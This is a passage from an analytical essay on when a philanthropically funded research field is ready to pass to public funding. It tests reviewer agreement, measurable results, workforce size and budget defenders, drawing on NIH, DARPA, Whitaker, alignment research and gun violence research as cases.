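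One possible explanation is that researchers in a settled field screen their own ideas before applying. Reviewers then see mostly competent proposals and disagree about which are most promising. In an unsettled field, they may disagree about whether a proposal is sound research at all. Both kinds of disagreement would lower the correlation, so we can't tell from the figures which kind a panel has. The second is much more damaging to a hand-off, because a panel whose members reject the field's methods may fund none of its projects, while a panel that picks somewhat randomly among competent projects still supports the field.

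### How reviewers treat new ideas

Even in a settled field, reviewers may mark down unusual proposals. Boudreau, Guinan, Lakhani and Riedl (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016) ran a real grant competition at a leading research university and randomly assigned reviewers to proposals, producing 2,130 reviewer-proposal pairs. Reviewers gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise, so filling a panel with specialists wouldn't necessarily help a new field.

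Teplitskiy, Peng, Blasco and Lakhani (2022) found the opposite for journals in *Is novel research worth doing?* Across 49 journals in the life and physical sciences, editors were more likely to accept papers that drew on unusual combinations of earlier work. The study was observational, and researchers with weak novel papers may not have submitted them to these journals. The two results could both be right, because journal reviewers judge finished results while grant panels judge proposals, and unfamiliar work is easier to doubt before it is done.

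That would make early private money valuable even where panels work well, because it can pay for the first results, as Whitaker's money did for Darrell Irvine. But neither study covered a field without settled methods, where reviewers might reject even finished results.

### Programme managers and unsettled work

Some public funders deliberately back unsettled fields, which looks like a counterexample to the test. In 1962 ARPA, as DARPA was then called, hired the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider to run its new information processing office. He paid for interactive computing at universities when hardly any had a computer science department. Computing had few agreed standards for judging proposals, but Licklider didn't need them because he could act on his own judgement.

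Materials science is an even closer match to a hand-off. In 1960 ARPA began paying for university laboratories that brought physicists, chemists and metallurgists together. ARPA's programme managers supported the field for its first dozen years, until NSF, a grant agency, took over the laboratories in 1972. But these are well-known successes, and the unsettled fields that ARPA tried and dropped are much less famous, so we can't infer how often this works.

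The counterexample narrows the test but doesn't refute it. A panel has to take its standards from the field, while a programme manager can set one alone by deciding which results will count. That standard may not last after the manager leaves unless the field has adopted it by then.

Grant agencies could in principle make the same kind of exception. The National Science Board, which oversees NSF, once argued for extra money to develop fields that had no paradigm yet. Pfeffer found little evidence that anyone had followed this advice.

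### Which receiving bodies need settled methods

Among public funders, grant agencies most need a field to have settled methods. A field whose methods are only partly settled is likely to lose to settled fields in open competition, and any money it does win may depend heavily on who sits on the review panel. A field that borrows mature methods from neighbouring disciplines is an exception, because reviewers from those disciplines can judge it fairly.

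A mission agency with programme managers can start funding a field when researchers agree only on the problem, but the foundation should check that the field is likely to have settled its methods by the time the programme ends.

An **institute inside government** can also start early, but it still needs some outside agreement on its methods. If ministers act on a finding and independent researchers then dispute the method behind it, the institute may lose the credibility that justified its budget.

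Pfeffer's list of the ways researchers can disagree helps to make the test observable. They may disagree about which questions matter, how to measure things, how to collect and analyse data, which theories to use, and how to decide between rival approaches. The first of these corresponds to the field's problems, the next three to its methods, and the last to which results count as progress. An outsider could look for the following signs:

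- **Problems.** Researchers in groups with different funders name mostly the same open problems when someone asks them separately. One survey of industrial and organisational psychology asked 105 people for the field's main research needs, and 106 of their 146 suggestions came from only one person each. A field like that would fail.
- **Methods.** Groups that did not train together use the same methods and can reproduce one another's results. A shared course or textbook is supporting evidence.
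- **Results that count.** The field has had at least one real dispute that evidence ended, and people on the losing side accepted it. Where no dispute has ended this way, researchers should at least be able to say in advance what result would change their minds.

A foundation could also run a trial before it commits to leaving. It would collect about 50 proposals, recruit two separate sets of reviewers who don't depend on its money, and assign four from each set to every proposal. A correlation near 0.6 between the two sets' scores would match what established NSF programmes achieved in 1981, and it would be unfair to demand more. The foundation should also read the comments to see whether reviewers disagree about a proposal's promise or about what counts as sound research.

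A field meets the test when all three signs are present and partly meets it when only the first is. A field whose researchers agree on the problems and on how to settle disputes, but use several rival methods, also partly meets it. Pfeffer would expect such a field to make good progress, since he thought variety in theory and method does little harm when researchers share their basic questions and have a way to choose between the answers. But a grant panel might still struggle with it, and a programme manager would probably suit it better for a few years.

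## Which results must a field be able to show?

A field that passes to public funding has to show progress to the officials and legislators who set the budgets for its review panels. Most of them can't judge whether the research is sound, as a panel of researchers can, so they ask for results they can check.

### Why public funders ask for measurable results

In the United States, the results a field must be able to show are partly a matter of law. *Title 31* of the U.S. Code requires each federal agency to publish a yearly plan covering every activity in its budget. In the plan, the agency must set goals in an "objective, quantifiable, and measurable form" and explain how it will verify its data. A companion provision, reprinted in Budget Counsel's *Title 31, U.S. Code (Selected)*, requires agencies to report results for the previous five years and explain any goal they missed. Congress's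 auditors review how well the system works.

Congress began this system in 1993, when the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs argued that Congress and federal managers lacked clear goals and information on results. The law applies to an agency's activities, and an agency may merge small ones in its plan, so a young research field might never be listed separately. But the programme's managers still have to justify it each year, and a field with no results to report is easy to cut.

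This pressure now applies to individual grants too. *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking*, a White House executive order of August 2025, objected to "too much unfocused research of marginal social utility" and, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), expects awards to include clear benchmarks for success. In May 2026 the White House budget office proposed a rule that would go further. According to Mondaq's *OMB Proposes Major Overhaul Of Federal Grant-Making Rules* (2026), political appointees would review awards and treat peer review as advice, and agencies could more easily end a grant that no longer served the programme's goals. Under such a rule, a field would have to persuade non-specialists grant by grant.

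### The questions DARPA asks

DARPA has a well-known way of asking for this kind of clarity. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, wrote eight questions that the agency uses to assess every proposed programme. In paraphrase, DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* asks:

1. What are you trying to do, in words without jargon?
2. How do people do it now, and where does that fall short?
3. What is new about your approach, and why should it work?
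4. Who would benefit, and how much?
5. What could go wrong?
6. What will it cost?
7. How long will it take?
8. Which "exams", midway and at the end, will show whether it worked?

ARPA-H, a newer agency for health research, uses the same questions and adds others, including one about cost and access, according to the University of Rochester (2024).

The eighth question, whether outsiders can check a field's progress, is usually the hardest for a research field. Cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can happen in a small cell at around room temperature, did very well on it. After experiments in Utah made the claim famous in 1989, any competent laboratory could test it by measuring whether the cell gave out more heat than it took in. Many tried, and the claim didn't hold up. String theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings, has a much better reputation but does worse on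 this question, because nobody knows how to build an experiment that would test it decisively. Public funders therefore need to know whether a field is good as well as whether outsiders can check its progress.

### Counts, shared tasks and outside use

*Title 31* separates output measures, which record activity or effort, from outcome measures, which compare a programme's results with its purpose. Research fields mostly report counts of papers, citations or software tools, which are outputs. These counts are easy to collect and available every year, but they mainly show that work is being done.

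A citation often doesn't show that somebody used the cited work. In *Citation Classification for Behavioral Analysis of a Scientific Field*, Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues (2016) labelled 1,969 citations by hand in papers on natural language processing (how computers handle human language). About 52% of the citations only gave background, about 19% marked a use of the cited paper's data or methods, and 1% extended its work. The researchers had deliberately added examples of rarer types, so the background share in ordinary papers is probably higher.

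**Shared tasks**, in which researchers test their methods on the same data and compare scores, are more informative because an outsider can follow the scores from year to year without understanding the methods. But a better score matters to the public only if performance on the real problem also improves, and gains on AI benchmarks have often not carried over.

**Outside use** means that people beyond the field rely on its results. Engineers may write a method into a standard, a company may build it into a product, or a regulator may require it. For example, from 2001 the European Union required tests of slaughtered cattle for prions, the misfolded proteins behind mad cow disease. But prion theory dates from 1982, so a funder waiting for this evidence would have waited nearly twenty years.

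### Can a network show that a field has formed?

Some researchers have looked for a sign of maturity that appears sooner. Bettencourt, Kaiser and Kaur (2009), in *Scientific discovery and topological transitions in collaboration networks*, mapped who had written papers with whom in eight fields. In such a network, each author is a point, and a link joins any two authors who have ever published together in the field. The number of links E grows with the number of authors N roughly as:

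E = A·N^α

A is a constant for each field. If the exponent α is 1, doubling the number of authors doubles the number of links, and the average author has as many collaborators as before. If α is above 1, the network gets denser as it grows.

Suppose a field with 100 authors and 150 links grows to 200 authors and 350 links. Then:

α = log(350/150) / log(200/100) ≈ 1.22

If α were 1, there would have been only 300 links. Each link joins two people, so the average number of collaborators per author has risen from 3 to 3.5.

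Bettencourt and Kaiser (2008), in *The dynamics of scientific discovery*, an earlier report on the same eight fields, give these values:

| Field | Authors | α |
|---|---|---|
| Cosmological inflation | 3,410 | 1.38 |
| String theory | 25,022 | 1.36 |
| Cosmic strings | 2,292 | 1.21 |
| Quantum computing | 7,518 | 1.21 |
| Carbon nanotubes | 25,464 | 1.17 |
| Scrapie and prions | 14,620 | 1.12 |
| H5N1 influenza | 1,281 | 1.05 |
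| Cold fusion | 1,637 | 0.99 |

As the successful fields grew denser, their scattered groups joined into one large cluster containing most of the authors. Bettencourt and Kaiser connect this to Kuhn's account of how a field settles on a paradigm. Quantum computing fits that account well, since it grew a little before 1994–95 without getting denser, and became denser only after it had a unifying framework. Cold fusion never formed a large cluster, despite 871 publications. Bettencourt and Kaiser's later study of nine fields, *Formation of Scientific Fields as a Universal Topological Transition* (2015), suggests that policymakers could treat this change as a sign that a topic has become a full field.

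A foundation would find this signal hard to use in deciding when to hand over a field. The comparison includes only one failed field, and its failure was already well known. The clusters joined up at very different sizes, from 18 authors in H5N1 influenza to 6,285 in sustainability science, so there is no threshold size to wait for. The formula also fits worst when networks are small, which is when a foundation would most want to use it.

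Other things can also raise the exponent. Bettencourt and Kaiser think that postdoctoral researchers, who change institutions every few years, may account for much of the pattern. They also accept that a denser network is probably necessary but not sufficient for a successful field, because an entire archive of preprints from many fields can show the same change. *Structure dynamics of evolving scientific networks* (2020) traces the growing density of networks in physics journals to papers with very many authors, and finds no such growth in disciplines without large collaborations. In the worked example, suppose that 20 of the 100 new authors write one paper together and the other 80 publish alone. The single paper creates 190 links, and α comes to 1.18 although most of the new authors have no co-authors.

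Even a real rise in the exponent doesn't mean a field has solved its problem. String theory has one of the highest values in the table but no experimental confirmation, and nobody has confirmed seeing a cosmic string. Prion research, which regulators have relied on for decades, is near the bottom. The exponent measures how closely researchers work together, so it is better evidence for the settled-methods test than for results.

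### Did language processing become a rapid discovery science?

The sociologist Randall Collins argued in 1994 that some fields become what he called rapid discovery sciences. Their researchers agree on topics and methods, build each new technique on an earlier one, and move on to new problems instead of reopening old disputes. He thought this was typical of the natural sciences and rare in the social sciences. Evans and colleagues looked for this pattern in a field's vocabulary. A later study by Jurgens and colleagues, published in a journal in revised form in 2018, looked at how researchers cite one another.

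They trained a program on the hand-labelled citations and ran it on 134,127 citations from nearly forty years of language-processing papers. They expected that as agreement in a field grew, researchers would spend less space defending their work against rivals and would compare it with the same few well-known papers. As they expected, the share of citations that compared or contrasted a paper with earlier work fell steadily, with a correlation of −0.90 with the year. The works that researchers did compare against, or use, each received more such citations. In 1991, papers on parsing (working out the grammatical structure of a sentence) made comparisons with a scattered set of earlier papers, none cited this way more than three times that year. By 2000, most made comparisons with a small core of papers.

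The program chose the right one of seven labels for only about 59% of test citations, compared with 13% for random guessing. Such errors would tend to weaken a trend rather than create one, unless the program's mistakes changed with the style of papers over the decades. A formatting rule also affected the measure. Around 2010 the main conferences stopped limiting the length of reference lists, and papers then used a larger share of their citations only to place the work in context. The measure showed this as a loss of agreement, but the extra space was probably the cause.

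More importantly, researchers can agree on which parser to beat while computers remain poor at handling language, as was roughly the case in 2000. Over the next two decades, neural networks trained on large amounts of raw text took over much of the work that parsers had done. The field's agreed tests probably helped, because newcomers could use them to show that their methods worked. But an official who took the rising agreement in 2000 as a sign that the problem was nearly solved would have been badly wrong.

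### What happens when grants depend on the measure

These measures become less reliable once money depends on them, and paper counts are a familiar example. Higher Ed Dive's *Trump officials plan to shift more research funding to individual scientists* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, complained in July 2026 that cutting research into the smallest publishable pieces is often better rewarded than attempting something ambitious. Kratsios was arguing for moving money away from universities, so he isn't a neutral source, but few academics would deny that the incentive exists.

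Citation counts may also be open to manipulation. Jurgens and colleagues found that how a paper presents its references helps predict how often others cite it over the next five years, even after allowing for its topic, venue and number of authors. For example, papers that cited more work as their motivation tended to receive more citations. This is a correlation, but if part of it is causal, authors could raise their counts by changing how they write.

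Funders could also inflate the measures of field formation without meaning to. A foundation that required joint applications from several laboratories would raise the network exponent. The exponent would then partly reflect the terms of the grants, and would no longer be good evidence that shared ideas had brought people together. This is a drawback of the policies Bettencourt and Kaiser recommend to bring scientists into more contact, though these may well speed up discovery. A foundation that made every grantee test on one benchmark would quickly concentrate the field's citations, whether or not researchers thought the benchmark was good.

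The people who rely on such figures are often the least able to notice this. *Title 31* requires agencies to verify their data and state its limits, which should catch false numbers, but a correct number can still measure the wrong thing. Measuring more doesn't solve this either, and Petrovich, in the study of foundation exits, warned against measuring too much.

### Why outside use is harder to inflate

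The best reply to this objection is that some results depend on people with no reason to favor the field. A company that builds a method into a product loses money if the method fails. A regulator who requires a test has to defend it in public, and sometimes in court. Researchers can add co-authors or split papers on their own, but they can't easily get outsiders to take these risks.

Outside use can still be misleading evidence, because researchers from the field may sit on the committee that writes the standard, a company may adopt a method mainly for publicity, and a regulator may choose a poor test because no better one exists. A standard that nobody follows should count for very little. It helps to ask whether users paid for the method, whether they kept using it after any subsidy ended, and what they did differently because of it.

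The more serious difficulty is that outside use comes late and favours applied work. *Title 31* offers a partial answer. When a programme's goals are hard to put into numbers, an agency can get permission to describe in words what a "minimally effective" and a "successful" programme would look like, precisely enough for someone independent to decide which description fits. A mathematical field could do the same by listing open problems in advance and saying which solutions would count as success. An outsider could then check each year which problems had been solved, with help from mathematicians elsewhere to confirm the proofs.

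### The results test in observable terms

To apply the results test, a foundation could recruit a technically literate person who neither works in the field nor depends on its money. Using only published material, that person would try to do the following:

1. Explain in a few plain sentences which problem the field is trying to solve.
2. Find the goals that researchers set at least a year earlier, and decide whether they met each one.
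3. Say why meeting those goals means that the problem has shrunk, using evidence from outside the field's own test data.

The field meets the test if the person can do all three and a second person, working separately, would reach much the same verdict. Outside use is usually the strongest evidence for the third step, but a shared task is enough if independent studies show that higher scores go with better results in practice. If the person can only count papers and tools or follow benchmark scores, the field partly meets the test. Nearly every active field gets that far, so a partial pass shouldn't reassure a foundation much.

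Meeting all the criteria isn't enough reason to move a field to public funding, because measurements against its goals may show no progress. Cold fusion would probably have met the criteria in 1990, but the measurements gave public funders good reason not to fund it.

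## How many trained researchers does a public programme need?

A field can have settled methods and results that outsiders can check, and still have too few trained researchers to spend a public budget well. Legislators can double a budget in a year, but a researcher usually needs most of a decade of training before leading a project. The amount a field can spend in a year without a sharp fall in the quality of its work is called its absorptive capacity.

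### What $50 million a year requires

Suppose a grant agency plans to spend $50 million a year on a field, an award costs $250,000 a year and lasts four years, and one application in five succeeds. The agency can keep 200 awards running. It makes 50 new ones each year, so it needs 250 applications a year.

*What If Congress Doubled R&D Spending on the Physical Sciences?* (Freeman and Van Reenen, 2009) gives real figures for award sizes and success rates at NSF and for NIH's R01, the standard grant for an individual scientist's laboratory. The table treats both award sizes as yearly amounts and keeps the four-year assumption.

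| $50 million a year | Assumed | NSF, 2006 | NIH, new R01 grants, 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost of an award | $250,000 | $134,595 | $382,782 |
| Awards running | 200 | 371 | 131 |
| New awards a year | 50 | 93 | 33 |
| Success rate | 20% | 21% | 19% |
| Applications a year | 250 | about 440 | about 170 |

These figures are almost twenty years old. Awards have probably grown more expensive since, which would reduce the number of people needed, but competition has become tougher. An interviewee in Statecraft's *What's Wrong with NIH Grants* puts NIH's success rate at 10% in 2025. At that rate the assumed programme would need 500 applications.

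If each applicant writes two proposals, about as many as successful NIH applicants needed in 2007, the 250 proposals a year come from 125 people. Another 150 are in the middle of an award, so the programme needs roughly 275 researchers who can lead a project, or fewer if some hold two awards. It also needs 100 reviewers who aren't applying that year, if each proposal gets four reviewers, as in the NSF experiment of 1981, and each reviewer takes ten proposals.

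Other kinds of receiving body need fewer leaders. A programme manager could spend the same $50 million on ten large teams, and an institute inside government needs no applicants, although it has to recruit and keep its own staff.

### Can money attract researchers from other fields?

The fastest way to fill a programme is to bring in established scientists from neighbouring fields, but they move less readily than funders tend to assume. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied NIH calls for proposals on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children. NIH set aside about $2 million to $3 million for each call.

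*Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), an article for a general audience, describes a comparison of scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning an NIH grant differed because of unrelated limits on the agency's budget. Later differences between them should therefore come from the grant. Winners published more than losers, and their papers were closer to the topic that NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years.

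Myers then used scientists' decisions about whether to apply to estimate how much funding it takes to get them to change direction. A scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million, or sixteen years of funding at $250,000 a year, to change their research by 30%, and changes of that size are common in the data. The abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gave a figure of an extra $1 million a year, four times the normal level of funding, for a fairly small change.

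Scientists cared much more about whether a funding call matched their past work than about how much money it offered. According to *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020), being in the top percentile for similarity to past work had about 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile.

Those who do move may also produce less influential work. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025) reports that the impact of new research falls steeply as researchers move further from their earlier work, and that this penalty has grown over five decades. The penalty also appears when an outside shock such as COVID-19 prompts the move, so a tendency for struggling researchers to change topic can't explain it.

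However, Myers found that targeted calls drew more productive scientists, which may more than repay the extra cost. A call can therefore be good value for an agency even if most of the winners later return to their old subjects. But targeted calls won't give a field a permanent workforce unless they continue. All of Myers's evidence comes from biomedicine, where a laboratory may own equipment that is useless for another topic. A machine-learning researcher could probably move into interpretability more easily, because the models and programming tools are much the same.

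### What a rapid rise does to young researchers

Training new people avoids the cost of switching, but a funder can easily train them too quickly. Between 1998 and 2003, Congress and two presidents raised NIH's annual budget from about $14 billion to $27 billion. Growth then nearly stopped, and after inflation, the 2007 budget was 6.6% smaller than the 2004 budget.

Freeman and Van Reenen used NIH's records to show that proposals for new R01 projects rose from 14,814 in 1997 to 18,738 in 2003. Proposals kept rising after NIH's budget levelled off, reaching 22,150 in 2006. Between 2003 and 2006, NIH cut the number of new awards from 4,526 to 3,612, so the success rate fell from 24% to 16%. For scientists who had never held an NIH grant, it fell from about 21% to 15%. Many researchers responded by submitting more proposals, which left them less time to review other people's.

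Researchers who had trained during the boom suffered most. Laboratories hired many more postdoctoral researchers while the number of senior scientists leading laboratories barely changed. These recruits later found few independent posts available. In the 1970s about three-quarters of postdocs found academic jobs, but Freeman and Van Reenen expected no more than 20% to 30% of the larger group in the 2000s to do so.

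The doubling didn't cause all of this. The ratio of postdocs to tenured faculty in the life sciences had already risen from 0.54 in 1987 to 0.77 in 1999, and the average age at a first R01 had been climbing since 1970. The study also has no comparison group to show what would have happened with steadier budgets. But the fall in success rates right after funding levelled off is harder to attribute to other causes.

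The mechanism is simple enough to write down. Freeman and Van Reenen borrow a model that economists use for investment in machinery:

K_t = I_t + (1 − δ)K_{t−1}

Here K_t is the number of researchers in year t, I_t is the number of newcomers that year, and δ is the share who leave each year. If a field has 200 researchers and 10% leave each year, it needs 20 newcomers a year to stay the same size. To double in two years, it needs 120 newcomers and then 130, but once it reaches 400 it needs only 40 a year. A training system built for 130 people a year would then train more than three times as many as the field needs. If the field instead doubles over five years, the yearly intake rises from 60 to 76 before falling to 40, a much smaller drop.

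Hiring staff and setting up laboratories also become disproportionately expensive when a field does a lot of both at once, which is another reason to go slowly. The foundation and the agency taking over should therefore plan their budgets together. If the foundation spends heavily just before it leaves, and the agency starts with a large programme that soon stops growing, young researchers will find fewer openings from both at about the same time.

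### How Whitaker built a workforce before it closed

The Whitaker Foundation came close to this problem, although it prepared better than most. It awarded $805 million in its lifetime, more than $710 million of it in biomedical engineering. It supported close to 1,500 early-career faculty members and over 400 graduate students.

The Whitaker Foundation also paid for things that would outlast its grants. According to the Washington Examiner's *Scientists lose funding opportunities with closing of Whitaker Foundation*, it gave Johns Hopkins $17 million in 1998, which the university used to put up a building, hire ten faculty members and develop new programmes. The Philanthropy Roundtable's admiring *Biomedical engineering willed into existence* reports that the number of departments in the field grew from 22 in the early 1990s to 80. Other accounts give smaller increases, partly because they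 cover different years. Departments matter for the workforce test because they have students to teach, so a university has a reason to keep paying its professors after the donor has gone.

Public funding took much longer to establish. According to NIBIB's own history, a bill to create an NIH institute for biomedical engineering failed in the late 1960s. NIBIB received its first appropriation only in February 2002, and its funding overlapped with Whitaker's for four years. By 2006 NIBIB had a budget of nearly $297 million, more than four times the $64 million Whitaker awarded in 2004.

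But 2006 was also a bad year to look for a first NIH grant. The institute's budget had dipped slightly, and the American Institute of Physics reported that a Senate committee wanted to add only $1 million for the next year. Raimond Winslow, a biomedical engineer at Johns Hopkins, expected Whitaker's closure and the tight NIH budget to have a "tremendously chilling effect" on research. The year before it closed, Whitaker gave 31 researchers grants that could not be renewed, some of them close to $100,000. *Weaned, via Whitaker*, in The Scientist, collected their advice to others in this position, which began with planning ahead.

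At least some of the next cohort managed with the institute's help. At its fifth anniversary in 2007, Joe Tien of Boston University said that the institute had "stepped in and saved us from financial ruin", and that it was more willing than other funders to pay for high-risk work. Tien was an invited speaker there, so we can learn little from this about the applicants the institute turned down. The field had enough trained people by then, but it is less clear whether there was enough public money for the youngest of them.

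### How many people work on alignment?

Counts of alignment researchers are rough and mostly come from inside the field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that tallies organisations and their staff, estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical group therefore doubled in three years, growing by about 26% a year.

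The tally probably misses people, since readers pointed out organisations it had left out and it excludes machine-learning researchers who spend only part of their time on safety. Publications suggest this wider group is now large. A count that used a language model to sort papers by title and abstract attributed only 150 of 954 safety papers in 2026 to specialist organisations or funders, compared with 5 of 9 in 2019. The boundary between safety and neighbouring topics is blurred, so the exact share matters less than the decline.

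The number of senior people matters more for a public programme, and it is certainly much smaller than 600. If a quarter of the technical group could lead a project (a guess, and perhaps a generous one), that would be 150 people, some of whom work for AI companies and wouldn't apply for grants. A $50 million grant programme needs about 275 project leaders. Unless it drew heavily on the wider group of machine-learning researchers, it would have to accept weak proposals or leave money unspent.

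New researchers often enter through short fellowships such as MATS, Pivotal and ERA, which pair them with experienced mentors. The Counterfactual, a blog that published a plan for spending AI philanthropy in 2026, criticises these fellowships for employing mentors and research managers but nobody to place graduates in permanent jobs. Some graduates move from one fellowship to the next. The plan assumes that philanthropists will pay to expand the fellowships, which is a weakness if the field is to pass to public funding. A donor-funded fellowship can introduce someone to a field, but it doesn't lead to a doctorate or a university post, and its intake could fall as soon as the donors leave.

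### Industry pay and the supply of supervisors

Universities would normally train new researchers, but they have lost many potential supervisors. The Counterfactual says that OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta have drawn leading machine-learning researchers out of academia with offers of up to five times their university salaries, and that most senior researchers at AI companies earn $500,000 to $1 million. A $250,000 award would cover three to six months of such a salary, leaving nothing for students or computing. Most public agencies couldn't pay that much anyway, because their rules or the university's pay scales limit salaries.

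When a professor leaves, the field also loses several future doctoral places, so the loss grows with time. In the model above, high industry pay raises δ among supervisors and lowers I a few years later. The prospect of this pay may also attract students to machine learning, but they still need supervisors. A public programme might therefore do more for the field at first by funding new professorships than by offering more project grants.

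### Could the field absorb billions?

In 2026 people in the field disagreed about how much more money it could use. The Counterfactual argued that research couldn't use billions of dollars because only a few thousand people work on AI risk. It recommended that most new money go to media campaigns and political work, where existing organisations can spend it.

The same post quotes more hopeful evidence from Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. Hazell's team had tripled its staff and roughly tripled its grants in a year, and it thought the impact of each dollar had stayed about the same. The team was often limited by its grantmakers' time. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had awarded $140 million in the previous year with three investigators, and The Counterfactual estimates that the whole field has only 30 to 60 grantmakers.

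Hazell's team was judging its own grants, probably before many had produced results, so this is fairly weak evidence that quality held up. It is also little help in judging whether the field could use billions of dollars. At $250,000 a person, $1 billion a year would employ 4,000 people, more than six times the technical workforce in the 2025 tally. The field could spend part of the money on computing, as The Counterfactual suggests, and part on higher salaries to draw people out of AI companies, though higher salaries would help only if they brought in new people. I think the two positions are mostly compatible, because the field could probably use a few hundred million dollars a year if it had more grantmakers, but not several billion, at least until it has more senior researchers.

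Public agencies are similarly short of people to award grants. *Written Testimony* (Ginexi, 2026), submitted to a House committee, cites an analysis in *Science* that American research agencies lost eleven scientists with doctorates for each one they hired between 2025 and January 2026. The net loss was more than 4,000, and NIH lost the most. Ginexi was arguing against the administration's grant policies, but the staffing figures come from federal data. An agency that has lost so many scientists will find it harder to learn a new field.

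### The workforce test in observable terms

Whether a field has enough people depends on the size and type of programme, so a foundation should settle both before it counts researchers. Under the same assumptions, a $5 million grant programme needs only 25 applications a year. A field might easily support that and still be far from ready for a $50 million programme.

For the first half of the test, the foundation would list researchers who have supervised a project through to publication, work somewhere that can hold a public grant, and say they would apply. A $50 million grant programme should have about 275 of them, plus about 100 qualified reviewers. People often say they would apply and then don't, so it would be safer to also run a small open call with the public body that would take over the funding. If outside reviewers find fewer than two fundable proposals for each award, the planned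 budget is too large.

The second half of the criterion is that the field can replace the researchers it loses without the first funder's money. The number of people who enter each year on a salary or stipend from a university, a public agency or a company must be at least as large as the number who leave. This count should exclude anyone whose training the first funder pays for, directly or through a fellowship. A field of 600 people that loses 10% a year would need 60 such entrants annually. The funder should also check where newcomers are three years later, because people who are still moving between temporary fellowships haven't replaced anyone.

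Biomedical engineering probably passed both parts of the test by 2006. Technical AI safety as a whole would struggle to pass the first part at $50 million a year, and whether it passes the second so far depends on how many doctoral students universities can train without donors' money.

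## Who has to defend a field's budget for public money to last?

A foundation grant usually lasts for the term set in its agreement, but American agencies have to win their budgets again every year. Riddle (2026) explains in *President Trump aimed to cut science funding* that the president proposes a figure for each agency, and Congress then passes appropriations, the laws that set how much the agency gets. A research programme can lose its money at this stage even if nobody doubts its science, because other programmes have more people defending them.

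For 2026, the president asked for a cut of nearly 40% at NIH, according to COSSA's *FY 2026 Final LHHS Appropriations Analysis* (2026). Congress refused, and gave most of NIH's institutes the same funding as before or slightly more. The exception was the institute for neurological disorders, which got an extra $90 million for research on Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. NASA received $24 billion, nearly $6 billion more than the president requested, after supporters of space science sent Congress over 100,000 messages. One of the campaign's organisers credits the messages for this result, but that may overstate their effect, since Congress protected most other science agencies too.

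Some programmes would do worse under the bill for the following year, 2027, which a House committee approved in June 2026 (Rock-Torcivia, 2026, *House bill puts $48.8 billion toward biomedical research*). NIH as a whole would gain 0.2%, with more than half of the increase going to the cancer and neurology institutes. The institutes for alcohol and drug abuse would lose almost $160 million between them. Addiction is a serious health problem, but it probably has fewer organised defenders than cancer.

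To last, a public programme needs an agency whose remit includes the field, because otherwise there is no budget line to defend. It also needs officials to turn the appropriation into calls for proposals and grants, and outside groups that will object to a cut, since agency staff work for the president and can't easily campaign against the president's budget.

### Does lobbying change what agencies fund?

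Disease charities provide the best evidence, because they lobby for research on particular illnesses and researchers can trace what NIH spends on each one. In *Can private money buy public science?*, Hegde and Sampat followed 955 rare diseases from 1998 to 2008 and looked at "soft earmarks", passages in the committee reports accompanying appropriations laws that urge NIH to study a particular disease. Hegde said in NYU Stern's *Prof. Deepak Hegde's research on the impact of lobbying on NIH funding* (2014) that NIH heeds these passages because it depends on the people who write them.

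When lobbying on a disease rose, soft earmarks for it tended to rise the next year. Roughly, if lobbying doubled for six diseases, Congress would add one earmark among them. Earmarks were associated with more NIH money, but only for grants where NIH had invited proposals on a topic. The estimated effect on these grants was 0.165 on a logarithmic scale, nearly three times its standard error, while the effect on projects that scientists had proposed themselves was 0.047, too small to distinguish from zero. Lobbying had no measurable effect on NIH spending apart from its effect on earmarks. NYU Stern's *New Research Finds that Special Interest Lobbying Does Influence NIH Research Funding* puts the overall effect at 3% to 15% of NIH's new spending on rare diseases.

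Hegde and Sampat compared each disease with itself over time, so permanent differences between diseases can't explain the result. They also controlled for deaths and the number of publications. But charities may lobby harder when a treatment seems near, and the number of publications would only partly measure how near it is.

Rachel Best (2012), in *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding*, studied 53 diseases from 1989 to 2007. The study combined NIH and Department of Defense spending with charities' tax records, testimony to Congress and mortality data. Mic's *Want National Institutes Of Health Research Funding?* reports that, in Best's study, each $1,000 of lobbying was associated with $25,000 more research money the next year.

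That ratio is a poor guide to what lobbying would achieve now. The period includes the five years in which Congress nearly doubled NIH's budget, and Best (2019), in *Budget Battles*, found that disease campaigns worked best when the budget was growing. As with Hegde and Sampat's study, it is hard to rule out that something else drove both the lobbying and the money. Still, both studies find that organised outsiders can influence where public research money goes. Hegde and Sampat find that they do so mainly by getting an agency to issue targeted calls, which is probably how a new field would want to receive its first public money.

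### Gun violence research lost its money twice

Federal support for gun violence research has disappeared, returned and mostly stopped again. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main federal public health agency, began funding this research in the 1990s as shootings rose. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the leading gun-rights lobby, opposed it. In 1996 Congress passed the Dickey Amendment, which forbids using federal funds to promote gun control. The amendment didn't forbid research, but Congress also earmarked $2.6 million of CDC's budget, the amount CDC had spent on firearm injury research, according to *Here Are the Gun Violence Research Projects the CDC Is Funding* by GIFFORDS, a group that campaigns against gun violence.

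CDC then largely avoided gun violence research for two decades. NIH kept funding a little, and The Verge Today repeats a medical journal's explanation that NIH, with its large budget, had less to fear from pro-gun members of Congress. In 2018 a new law clarified that CDC could study the causes of gun violence, but Connecticut Public (2019) reports that Congress gave it no money to do so.

In May 2018 the Laura and John Arnold Foundation, now called Arnold Ventures, put up $20 million for a National Collaborative on Gun Violence Research, which RAND, a policy research institute, would run. Arnold Ventures' *Research Collaborative Formed to Study Gun Violence* (2018) says the aim was to catalyse federal funding. The Washington Free Beacon's *Private Group Pledges Nearly $10 Million to Gun Research* reports that the collaborative's committee consulted the NRA and the gun industry's trade association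 as well as gun-control groups before it made any awards. In July 2019 the collaborative gave $9.8 million to 17 projects.

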